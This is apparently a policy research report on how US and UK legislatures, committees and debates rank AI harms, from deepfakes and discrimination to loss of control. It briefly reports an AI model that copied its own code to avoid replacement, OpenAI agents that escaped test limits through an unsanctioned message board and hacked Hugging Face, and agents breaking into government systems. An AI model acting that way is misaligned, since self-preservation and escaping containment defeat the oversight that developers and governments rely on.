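- a score of 2 means a brief mention, with no specific measure against it
- a score of 3, "good coverage", means explicit measures with clear procedures, usually a paragraph or more

Good coverage is more than a mention but need not be a binding duty. A detailed order for a study could earn a 3.

In the pilot, the most covered risks were governance failure, attacks on AI systems, and lack of transparency. In the later version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists attacks on AI systems first, then governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The least covered are the welfare of AI systems, risks from many AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

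Governance failure should probably come off the list. The category covers cases where rules and oversight do not keep up with AI, but the model tended to assign it to any document that used the vocabulary of governance, as nearly all laws do. The MIT team acknowledges this error. A note on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier version of the map, says the model identified the category too poorly to rank it among the most covered risks.

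### Loss of control and dangerous capabilities in federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It uses the model's ratings of 684 enacted and proposed federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows some of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Good coverage as a share of mentions |
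|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 | 39% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 | 45% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 19% |
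| Many AI systems interacting | 9 | 1 | 11% |

The row on AI pursuing its own goals is the closest match to loss of control. About one in eighteen federal documents mentions AI pursuing its own goals, roughly as many as mention inequality and worse jobs, and ten documents cover it in detail. The row on dangerous capabilities concerns what a system can do, such as deceive people, help build weapons or copy itself. The resulting harm could come from a malicious user, the system itself or a failure, so this row mixes misuse with loss of control. Catastrophic risk has no row of its own, and adding rows together to make one would count some documents twice.

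Federal documents mention dangerous capabilities more often than unfair discrimination, by 123 mentions to 87, while the counts for good coverage are close, at 40 and 37. These figures do not support the general complaint that Congress and the agencies write about bias and ignore very capable models. However, federal documents rarely discuss a system acting against its developers, and about three-quarters of those that do give it no more than a few sentences.

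Hung and colleagues' appendix swaps the definitions of fraud and weapons, so each appears beside the other's label. This is probably a typesetting error, but if the counts belong with the definitions rather than the labels, weapons and cyberattacks would have 160 mentions instead of 112.

Hung and colleagues do not separate enacted documents from proposed ones, so their figures do not show how many of the ten detailed documents on AI pursuing its own goals are law. Among the archive's documents that are binding or would be if enacted, MIT AI Risk Initiative found that 43% were enacted, 46% were defunct, and the rest were still proposals. If the ten followed that pattern, four or five would be law. The real number is probably lower, because ETO found few demanding requirements in the laws Congress has enacted. A few proposals may still pass, since several of those that became law took more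 than a year to be enacted, one of them 664 days.

### State bills

State legislatures pass far more AI laws than Congress does, and on different subjects. The best count for the early years is in Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn's *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States*, which uses the yearly lists of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). From 2019 to 2024, state legislators introduced 888 AI bills, 470 of them in 2024, and legislatures approved 142.

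| Topic, 2019–2024 | Introduced | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies and task forces | 169 | 36 | 21% |
| Government use of AI | 296 | 52 | 18% |
| Responsible use, mainly against bias | 138 | 16 | 12% |
| Private-sector use | 264 | 23 | 9% |

Legislatures approved bills about their own government's use of AI at about twice the rate of bills about companies' use. This may be because companies have lobbyists, because rules for state agencies are easier to enforce, or both, but the table does not show which.

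About half of the bills in the same data fall under one topic and a third under two, but Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn also found a few "super bills" that cover many more. Their examples of approved ones are a Maryland bill with six topics, a Florida bill with seven and a Washington bill with eight. The Florida and Washington bills create advisory bodies, and the Maryland bill governs the state's own AI systems. None of the three mainly imposes duties on private companies. Legislators may be able to combine many harms easily when nobody outside government has to comply, and the difficulty may start with binding duties on companies. Three examples are too few to establish this, but the vote-trading arithmetic in the previous section also supports it, because members have little reason to oppose a section that places no burden on their constituents.

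Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) report a similar order for 2025 in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute. Government use made up 20% of more than 1,000 bills, followed by consumer protection with 113 bills and transparency with 91. They think that states regulate where people can easily see a harm and officials can enforce a rule. Sexual deepfakes and fraud fit that description, but loss of control does not, since a state attorney general would struggle even to detect a breach.

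States also differ in how many of their bills they pass. On the five most common topics in 2025, New York considered 76 bills and passed few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. Ranking states by bills introduced would put New York well ahead on AI.

The leading subjects change when only laws are counted. Hayden counted 276 laws enacted between 2023 and 2025. Among those on how people use AI, the largest group covers government use and the second largest covers deepfakes.

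| Subject of state law, 2023–2025 | Laws |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 82 |
| Consumer protection | 69 |
| Budget items for AI | 43 |
| Economic development | 20 |
| Contracts and personal rights | 17 |

The 82 deepfake laws include 26 on sexual images of children, 29 on sexual images of adults and 30 on political deepfakes, and some laws fall into more than one group. Most rules on sexual images punish the person who makes or shares the images. Among consumer protection laws, Hayden found 26 on automated decisions and discrimination, 19 on transparency and 10 on chatbots.

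Catastrophic risk does not appear in the table, although California and New York have both enacted laws on it. Hayden classifies those laws as transparency laws, along with rules that make businesses tell customers they are talking to a chatbot. This is defensible because both laws require developers to publish safety plans, but a reader who looked only at the headings would conclude that no state had acted on frontier models.

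Hayden wrote the memo to rebut the White House's claim that states were creating a confusing patchwork, and has an interest in showing that few laws bind AI companies. The figures support that point, since only 33 of the 276 laws, in 12 states, contain rules specific to AI developers or organizations that use AI systems.

### Why the trackers disagree

Counts of state AI bills in 2025 differ widely. In *How different states are approaching AI*, written for the Brookings Institution, Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025) counted 260 introduced and 22 passed by 27 June. Hayden cites the policy-tracking firm MultiState for 1,136 introduced and 136 enacted over the year, and the primer *Mapping AI Policy* gives figures of more than 1,200 and almost 150. Dawson and colleagues note that trackers define an AI bill differently. Their count also stops in June, before some governors had finished signing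 bills.

The share of bills that had passed varies less across the three counts than the totals do. It was about 8% in the Brookings count and roughly 12% in the other two.

Counts by subject are less stable. In their snapshot, Dawson and colleagues found that none of the 53 bills on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse images had been signed into law. None of the 33 on elections had been signed either, but six of the 13 on employment had. In Hayden's three-year count, however, deepfakes are the subject of more laws than anything except government use. Many states had passed their deepfake laws before 2025, so a bill that failed that year may have failed because the state already had such a law. The number of bills that pass in a single session is therefore a poor measure of how much a legislature cares about a harm.

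The totals for 2026 are less complete. By March, the White House adviser David Sacks was citing 1,200 AI bills introduced in the states that year, more than MultiState had counted for all of 2025. The April edition of the law firm Orrick's *AI Law Center Monthly Updates* reported new laws in 13 states on chatbot safety, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, all of which are present harms. Chatbots had accounted for only 10 of Hayden's 276 laws, so that subject at least seems to be growing.

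### Equal weight for unequal laws

A simple count gives a one-line order for a study the same weight as a licensing regime. The invented AI Protection Act from the first section of this report awards deepfake victims $50,000 but only allows a study of job losses. An AGORA annotator would ignore the Act's frightening opening section but would probably tag all four harms, because even the optional study is operative text. On MIT's three-point scale, the sections on deepfakes, hiring and frontier models might all score 3. Neither the tags nor these scores would show the differences in penalty that decided the earlier ranking.

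*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) rates 21 laws, standards and company policies on how they address each of 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 means the document does not address the risk, and 3 means it contains both provisions and a way to enforce them. The average was 0.64, so the typical document did not refer to the typical risk. On alignment and control, the European Union's AI Act scored 1.3 and Anthropic's voluntary safety policy scored 2.3. These scores are one person's judgment, and the comparison favors Anthropic, because the company can rewrite its own policy but not the AI Act. Still, the scores reflect binding duties and penalties better than a count of tags does.

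Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, score how strongly a proposal stresses each of five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They warn that results from commercial language models vary with the model and the wording of the request. The same warning applies to the MIT map, because one commercial model produced all of its ratings.

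Leaving out older, general laws also distorts the counts. Hung and colleagues compared their counts with the views of 272 experts on which industries are most vulnerable to AI risks. The experts gave finance the highest possible median rating on 17 of the 24 risks, yet for every broad type of risk, fewer than 30% of the documents covering it mention finance. Banks already have to follow detailed rules that never mention AI, and AGORA omits those rules. It also omits the laws that made hiring discrimination illegal long before employers used software to screen applicants. A low count can therefore mean that legislators neglected a harm or that they dealt with it decades ago. Much less older law covers loss of control, so its low count is harder to justify.

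The mix of documents matters most when people quote the MIT ranking as a list of what "governments" care about. The archive consists mostly of American documents in English, most of them federal. Dozens of state laws address sexual deepfakes, but the federal figures have no separate row for them. MIT's list puts child sexual abuse material under toxic content, and humiliating or sexual images made of people under fraud, scams and manipulation. A similar map of state laws would probably rank those two risks higher and attacks on AI systems much lower.

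The way AGORA divides documents also limits what it can show about bundling. Staff split an NDAA into separate entries, so researchers must recombine them to see which AI provisions were in the same act. A law that deals only with AI usually stays whole, with one set of tags for all its sections. When Arnold and colleagues described the archive in 2024, annotators had begun tagging some long documents section by section but had not yet added the results to the public data. Even with those tags, testing for crowding out would require successive versions of the same bill.

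## What legislative committee reports put first

Counts of bills show what legislators tried to write into law, but seldom why they chose one harm over another. Committee reports give a better idea of the reasons, because members hear witnesses for weeks or months and then agree on a text that explains their concerns. But a committee can spend a chapter on a harm without requiring anyone to act on it, so its priorities may differ a good deal from those of the laws that follow.

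### Eighteen state reports

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, collected the reports of AI committees in US states. For each state they ran up to 64 Google searches, combining words for a branch of government ("general assembly", "governor"), for AI and for a committee ("task force", "working group"), and checked the top ten results by hand. They found committees in 31 states and reports from 18 of them.

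Not all of these reports come from committees of legislators. Georgia's came from a Senate study committee, but Wisconsin's came from a governor's task force on the workforce, and Oklahoma's is a strategy for using AI in state agencies. The reports run from 5 to 100 pages, and more than half date from 2024. The oldest, Vermont's, came out in 2020, well before ChatGPT, and the newest came out in 2025.

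The researchers scored each report separately on its coverage of AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health, education and agriculture. A score of 0 meant no mention, 1 a passing mention and 2 a substantive discussion. With eighteen reports, an area could get at most 36 points for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services got 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health got 23 and 17. No committee mentioned any risk in agriculture. Across the nine areas, benefits outscored risks by far more than chance would produce.

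The committees' instructions explain part of this gap. Eleven of the 18 listed economic growth among their aims and ten wanted AI to improve government services, though 15 also wanted responsible governance. The scoring probably explains another part. Committees tended to discuss risks such as bias and misinformation in general terms instead of area by area, and a general chapter on bias adds little to the risk score for health or transportation.

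To compare the committees with researchers, Migineishvili and colleagues matched each risk in the reports to MIT's list of 24 AI risks, which the federal counts in the previous section also use. They then checked how many of the 65 research documents behind that list mention the same risk. A single mention was enough, but it had to describe a risk, so "there is a risk that individual data is leaked" counted and "Data privacy is important" did not. The federal column below comes from Hung and colleagues' figures.

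| Risk | State committee reports | Research documents | Federal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% | 13% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 59% | 27% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% | 5% |
| Attacks on AI systems | 16% | 37% | 49% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% | 16% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% | 18% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0% | 48% | 6% |

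Migineishvili and colleagues put cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm at 13% in their text but 16% in their table. The table is almost certainly right, since three of 18 reports is just under 17% and no whole number of reports comes to 13%.

State committees mention discrimination and job losses about as often as researchers do. They are more likely than researchers to mention AI that works worse for some groups than for others (50% vs. 17%) and AI whose workings nobody can see (50% vs. 33%). But only three of the 18 mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none mentions AI pursuing its own goals, the closest match to loss of control. The test for flagging differences was lenient, so the smaller gaps in the table are less reliable than this one.

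Still, comparing 0% with 48% makes the states look more unusual than they are. The 65 research documents are on MIT's list because they classify AI risks. Someone who sets out to list every risk will include some that a task force on Wisconsin's workforce has no reason to raise. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

The federal documents are a fairer comparison, although a language model rated them and people coded the state reports. If state committees mentioned AI pursuing its own goals at the federal rate, we would expect about one of the 18 reports to mention it, and there would be a better than one in three chance that none did. The committees' silence on loss of control is therefore ordinary for American government documents, but their attention to discrimination and jobs is unusually high. Some of that difference arises because a 60-page report has more room for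 mentions than a section of a defense bill. But extra room should raise the figures in every row of the table, and those for weapons, dangerous capabilities and loss of control are not higher in the state reports.

The search also included only one committee from each state. California's entry is a 2023 report on generative AI that the governor ordered. The 18 do not include the March 2025 draft report from the state's working group on frontier models, which the governor set up after vetoing SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. If that draft had been included and had mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, the figure would have risen from 0% to about 5%.

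Most of the committees asked for only modest steps, and many recommended teaching the public about AI or studying it further. Vermont's committee advised against any new state regulation of AI, Connecticut's wanted a permanent advisory committee, and Georgia's urged the legislature to keep updating the law but did not name a law to update. Texas's committee was an exception and proposed mandatory risk assessments for high-risk AI in both government and business. Judged by the four marks of rank from the first section, most of the harms in these reports were only mentioned.

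Industry also had more input than any other group into at least some of the reports. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from companies, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. This may help explain why benefits scored so well. Industry participation does not obviously explain the lack of discussion of loss of control, since executives of the leading AI companies have publicly warned about it.

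Committees may still matter for what a state enacts. Migineishvili and colleagues cite earlier research that found states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. That fits the reports' emphasis on present harms, but a state whose legislators already care about consumers could easily both form a committee and pass such laws.

### California's two kinds of risk

Counting how often a committee mentions each harm cannot show how it weighs one against another. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) puts two kinds of harm side by side. It is a background paper written to inform members for a hearing on 27 May 2025, not a set of agreed recommendations.

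Automated decision systems are programs that score or sort people to help decide who gets a job, a home, medical care or bail. The committee calls the risks of these systems "concrete, common". It calls the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" but says their consequences "may be catastrophic or even existential".

The evidence for the two differs in kind. For automated decisions, the committee could list failures that had already affected people:

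- A county in Pennsylvania chose which families to investigate with a tool whose data came only from families on public services, so it singled out poorer parents.
- A health care program gave Black patients lower risk scores than White patients who were equally sick.
- Hundreds of hospitals used a tool to predict sepsis, and a later study found that it missed two-thirds of cases.
- Toronto relied on a system to predict unsafe water, and its beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was in fact unsafe.

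For frontier models, the evidence came mostly from experiments. MIT students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Researchers changed a drug-design program to reward toxicity, and it produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. In another test, an AI model due for replacement copied its own code to the computer meant for its successor.

The committee takes the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by nearly 100 experts. Legislators who act on thin evidence may pass rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, it may be too late to act. The committee asks how the legislature should weigh these two risks and leaves the answer to its members.

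For automated decisions, the report describes a pending bill that would give people notice, a way to opt out, a chance to correct their data and a right to appeal, and would require outside audits. Each of these helps an individual with a particular decision. For frontier models, the report describes published safety practices, whistleblower protection, incident reports, outside evaluation and red teaming. These mostly produce information, which is a sensible response to the dilemma because it would help the legislature decide whether to go further. But the harm with the worst possible consequences therefore gets the milder remedies. Independent evaluation is on both lists, so a single law could plausibly build an auditing industry that serves both.

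The paper covers automated decisions first, as one might expect from a committee that deals with privacy and consumer protection. The half on frontier models is longer, though, and has 67 of the 113 footnotes, compared with 41 for automated decisions. I would not read much into that, since a new and disputed subject takes more explaining, but the committee's remit clearly did not stop it from covering frontier models.

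The judgment "speculative and remote" applied to May 2025. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The UK House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister from Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, describes the incident. A committee repeating the California exercise now would have at least one real case to put in the frontier half.

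### Two British reports

Two other committees of the UK Parliament published reports on AI in the autumn of 2026, nine weeks apart. Both want new laws that bind the companies building AI systems, but they start from different harms.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has six members from each House. Its report of 14 September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on the rights to equality, privacy, and an effective remedy for people who suffer harm. Its examples are all present harms: sexual deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that fall hardest on Black and minority ethnic people, systems that flag workers for discipline without good reason, and facial recognition cameras in public places.

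The inquiry began in July 2025. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral sessions with academics, campaigners, regulators, technology companies and the AI minister. At the last session, in February 2026, members asked about existential risk as well as misinformation and child safety, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Regulators told the committee that they lacked resources more than legal powers. But the article also reports that three of the main regulators, including those for communications and privacy, have no power to refuse a new AI product.

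In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a single AI bill and a single independent regulator. The bill would sort AI systems by risk and require prior approval for those that could seriously harm human rights. Everyone in the supply chain would have to check for such harm, in proportion to their role. The committee says large developers can currently pass legal liability on to the smaller organizations that use their systems.

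The committee would ban some uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and inappropriate profiling. It would also ban developing or providing "very powerful AI systems", including artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks) and superintelligence, if they risk widespread and very serious harm, "including the capacity to evade effective human control". *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes this passage.

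The toughest measure on frontier AI in either report, a ban, comes from the committee that put discrimination and privacy first. It is easy to miss. In its summary, the committee says only that the "most dangerous uses" should be banned, and its press release does not mention superintelligence. The section on prohibitions takes up about one of the 75 pages before the conclusions. The ban is also far from ready to enforce, because a public consultation would still have to settle the details, including how to tell in advance that a system might evade control.

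The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, opens with AI's economic benefits and argues that Britain will get them only if people trust the technology. The committee's main worry is that frontier AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage it. It cites AI agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems, and a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. It also worries about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because developers cannot take them back after release.

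This committee worked much faster, agreeing its report four weeks after its first hearing on the subject on 13 October. The hearing began with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered them, followed by government officials and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The report also draws on an earlier inquiry into AI and the workforce, and the committee describes it as the first in a series.

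The report identifies ten gaps in British law. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable, AISI can examine models only if companies agree, and no independent body has to verify companies' safety claims. Developers do not have to control how they use a model internally before release, prove that it is safe, or report incidents. The government cannot halt a deployment. The other gaps concern releases that cannot be undone, compensation for victims, and protection for whistleblowers.

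The two sets of proposals have a lot in common:

| | Human rights committee | Business committee |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Prior approval for high-risk systems | Legal access to models and evidence of safety |
| Stopping a system | Bans on some uses and on uncontrollable AI | Power to restrict or halt deployment |
| Duty on developers | Checks to prevent unacceptable risk to human rights | A general duty to prevent harm |
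| Victims | Clearer explanations and ways to challenge decisions | Better rules on liability and redress |

The overlap supports Tokson and colleagues' argument that one set of powers over developers could serve both present harms and catastrophic risk. It does not show that both belong in one bill, and the committees differ on that. The human rights committee wants a single wide bill. The government's July 2024 promise, as Rijo recalls, was narrower, with requirements only for developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, ministers had not introduced a bill. The Commons committee lists five approaches that it thinks may all be necessary: targeted laws, the duty to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

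Each committee writes little about the other's subject. The Commons report has a chapter of about two pages on digital rights, and its summary never mentions discrimination. The human rights committee gives AISI about two pages and describes it as having no statutory power and relying on companies' voluntary cooperation.

### How far the remit decides

Committees may rank harms according to their job. This could explain why the Joint Committee on Human Rights started with rights, since its mandate is to examine how laws and policies affect them, as its chair reminded witnesses at an earlier session. But the mandate did not require it to start with those three. The right to life is a human right too, and an engineered pandemic would violate it on an enormous scale, so the committee could have put catastrophic risk first without leaving its remit. The committee itself justified its ban on uncontrollable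 AI by "very serious human rights risks".

The Commons committee did something similar when it presented safety as a condition of economic growth. In both cases, the committee's remit seems to have shaped the reasons it gave more than the subjects it covered.

The Commons Business and Trade Committee's priorities also changed within a few months. On 8 July 2026 it was still questioning ministers about jobs and companies, in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). By October, under the same chair, Liam Byrne, it had opened an inquiry into AI security.

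The committee's remit had also changed, which complicates the comparison. The remits of Commons departmental committees follow those of government departments, and in July a new prime minister moved the AI minister into an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The news had changed too, and the committee cited whistleblowers, resignations and warnings from security officials as reasons for the new inquiry. Because the remit and the news changed at the same time, nobody can say how much each contributed to the difference.

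Timing also complicates the comparison between the two reports. The human rights committee held its last hearing five months before the OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, and the Commons committee held its first hearing three months after. The human rights committee notes that many high-profile developments had occurred since it finished taking evidence. If it had opened its inquiry in October 2026, it might have written much more about loss of control.

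Onwurah's committee helps to separate the two influences because it was responding to the same news as the others. Her letter, dated 4 September, ten days before the human rights report, begins with four questions about the OpenAI incident, including whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In February, before the incident, she had attended the human rights committee's last session as a guest. The transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that she asked the AI minister whether Britain could cope with frontier systems and whether AISI should have a legal basis. The regular members asked mostly about discrimination, privacy, data and redress. A committee's remit, or its members' interests, seems to make a difference even when the news is the same.

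By contrast, an older report, published in early 2024 by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, put nearer-term risks first. The committee was examining large language models, the technology behind chatbots and the most capable AI of the day. It called the government's "apocalyptic concerns" exaggerated and gave priority to risks such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material, rather than loss of control, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. It did not rule out catastrophe, and it wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, as the technology lawyers' group SCL reports.

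I think a committee's remit largely decides which harm it starts with, and that evidence and recent events decide how seriously it takes the rest. Two cases and a few letters are weak support for this. It would help to compare a committee's reports on the same subject before and after a major incident, with no change in its remit.

If this reading is right, a single report is weak evidence of how a whole legislature ranks harms. Britain has several committees on AI, and each can put a different harm first without overriding the others. Whoever decides which recommendations become law then has to choose between these priorities.

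### What the government answered

The British government normally has two months to reply to a committee report, so ministers had until mid-November to answer the human rights committee and have until mid-January 2027 to answer the Commons committee. Ministers' statements to the committees, in person and by letter, show how their position has changed.

In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the human rights committee that existing laws on equality, privacy and online safety already apply to AI, and that sector regulators should enforce them. Narayan welcomed the shift in international discussion since the first AI safety summit from "abstract, very long-term questions" to people's "lived experience", such as child safety and violence against women and girls. The minister also saw no reason to reform AISI, which already had better access to unreleased models than any other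 body.

Ministers were at that point ranking harms by whether people had already suffered them, and fixing the law one gap at a time. Narayan's main example was chatbots, some of which the Online Safety Act did not cover. The government had asked Parliament for powers to extend the Act to them. When Onwurah asked whether anyone had reviewed the gaps in AI regulation as a whole, Narayan had not seen such a review. This method works reasonably well for chatbots, where bereaved parents can explain what went wrong. But ministers using it would not find a gap in the rules on loss of control until something had gone wrong there too.

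By September the tone had changed. Nine days after the human rights report, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the "overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people" and that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration, but did not promise a bill.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further in a hearing on 30 November, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He read from a letter that AISI had sent the day before. AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham also said that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

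Burnham then set out four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies. And governments should aim for the greatest benefit from AI while closing down the risks.

Byrne told Burnham that the principles echo the Commons report, and most of them do. Incident reporting, independent verification and the ability to intervene are among the ten gaps the report lists. But Burnham did not offer the legal force that the committee wants behind the principles. He presented them as the start of an international conversation, to continue when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The principles do not include discrimination, privacy or remedies for individuals, which are the human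 rights committee's three main concerns.

The hearing is poor evidence that concern about loss of control had displaced the human rights report. Burnham was answering a question from Byrne about cyberattacks and loss of control, and might have given a different set of principles if asked about facial recognition. The government also had not adopted the human rights committee's approach before the alarm over frontier AI, since Narayan was already defending the existing laws in February.

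## What members say in debates and hearings

In a debate, any member can name the harm that worries them most without getting others to agree or act, whereas a committee has to agree on its report. Speeches therefore record the views of far more members than committee reports do, but they are weaker evidence of what a legislature will enact.

### AI speeches in 33 parliaments

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examines how politicians talk about AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches that members of 33 national parliaments gave between January 2023 and April 2026. They left out procedural remarks and used only the lower chamber where a parliament has two.

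The researchers first searched the speeches for words about AI, automation and algorithms in many languages, which produced 19,411 candidates. They kept the search broad because they could discard false matches later but could not recover missed speeches. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read each candidate in its original language and found that 5,317 connected the technology to work. For those, it recorded whether the speaker saw a threat, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done. The researchers did not tell the model the speaker's party, though speeches often reveal it. The model agreed with a human coder about relevance on 97.8% of 538 speeches and on 85.8% of a harder set of 190.

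Candidate AI speeches made up 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The share of these candidates about work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two percentages for each period gives the lower rows of this table.

| Share of all speeches | 2023 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI search | 1.06% | 1.70% |
| Matched, and about work | 0.19% | 0.57% |
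| Matched, but not about work | 0.87% | 1.13% |

Members brought up AI and work three times as often in 2026 as in 2023, and work's share of AI speeches rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches on other AI subjects also grew, by about 30%, so the larger share doesn't show that jobs were crowding out other AI harms. AI remains a small subject, and the top row probably overstates how often it comes up because it still includes the false matches.

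Members mostly wanted to speed up AI. Of the responses they proposed in speeches on AI and work, 55.2% were enablement and investment, such as help for firms that adopt AI. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation, such as income support or shorter working hours, 2.3%. A rougher sorting by topic suggests that more than a third of the regulation group was about copyright, creative work and the media, and only 13% was about matters like software that manages workers. US state committees also wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks, so this optimism isn't limited to debates.

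Party made little difference to how often members raised the subject, but a large difference to what they said. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view called AI a threat to work. Among conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties, 80–86% of such speeches described AI as an opportunity and about a third described it as a threat (a speech could do both). Social democrats described it as an opportunity and as a threat about equally often. Radical-right members talk about AI much as other conservatives do, which is surprising because workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right.

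Parties in government were also more optimistic than parties in opposition. Chueri and Törnberg do not claim that taking office causes this, but the difference is a reason to be careful with speeches by ministers, who have a national AI strategy to defend.

The study does not measure catastrophic risk. If a member warned that AI could kill millions but never mentioned jobs, the researchers counted the speech toward the 1.70% and coded nothing else about it. They treated 14,094 speeches this way, and these must also include most of what members said about deepfakes, privacy and weapons. Chueri and Törnberg plan to publish their data, so someone could sort these speeches by harm. Even then, the count would omit committee hearings, upper houses and everything after April 2026, which together account for much of the talk about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person).

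### Six Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including the one where Dario Amodei warned about biological weapons. Leach read about 15 hours of testimony, marked passages of one to six lines, and grouped them into themes.

Three themes came up again and again among industry witnesses, and senators took them up:

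- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies must lead it, or China will.

Senators sometimes dropped witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, hoped that AI would one day help cure cancer but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

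Leach concludes that these themes let legislators overlook present harms such as discrimination and environmental damage. The hearings only partly support this, because one of the six was about journalism and another was about election deepfakes. Leach does not count how often each theme appeared, so the analysis cannot show how much time senators gave to any harm.

The evidence that senators got these ideas from industry is also mixed. Leach quotes both an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it two hearings before the executive did. Industry also made up a smaller share of the witnesses than Leach suggests. Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight of them worked for technology companies, and Leach labels two professors as partly industry.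 Industry was therefore the largest group, at 38% to 48% of witnesses, depending on how the professors are counted.

The belief that nobody can stop AI also weakens the case for strict rules on catastrophic risk. Two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a few years away, yet said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." A senator can rank loss of control among the most serious harms and still rule out the strongest remedy, so a speech about danger is poor evidence of how the senator would vote on a particular duty.

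### Who in Congress talks about superintelligence

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to a census of members' views on AI. Its author spent a few hundred dollars having the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for every member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried about human extinction, and how much they focused on China.

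The post names 21 members who take AGI seriously, about 4% of Congress. Its short notes on each allow a further split.

| What the member emphasizes | Democrats and Bernie Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's dangers, at least to some extent | 10 | 4 |
| Mainly the race with China | 1 | 6 |

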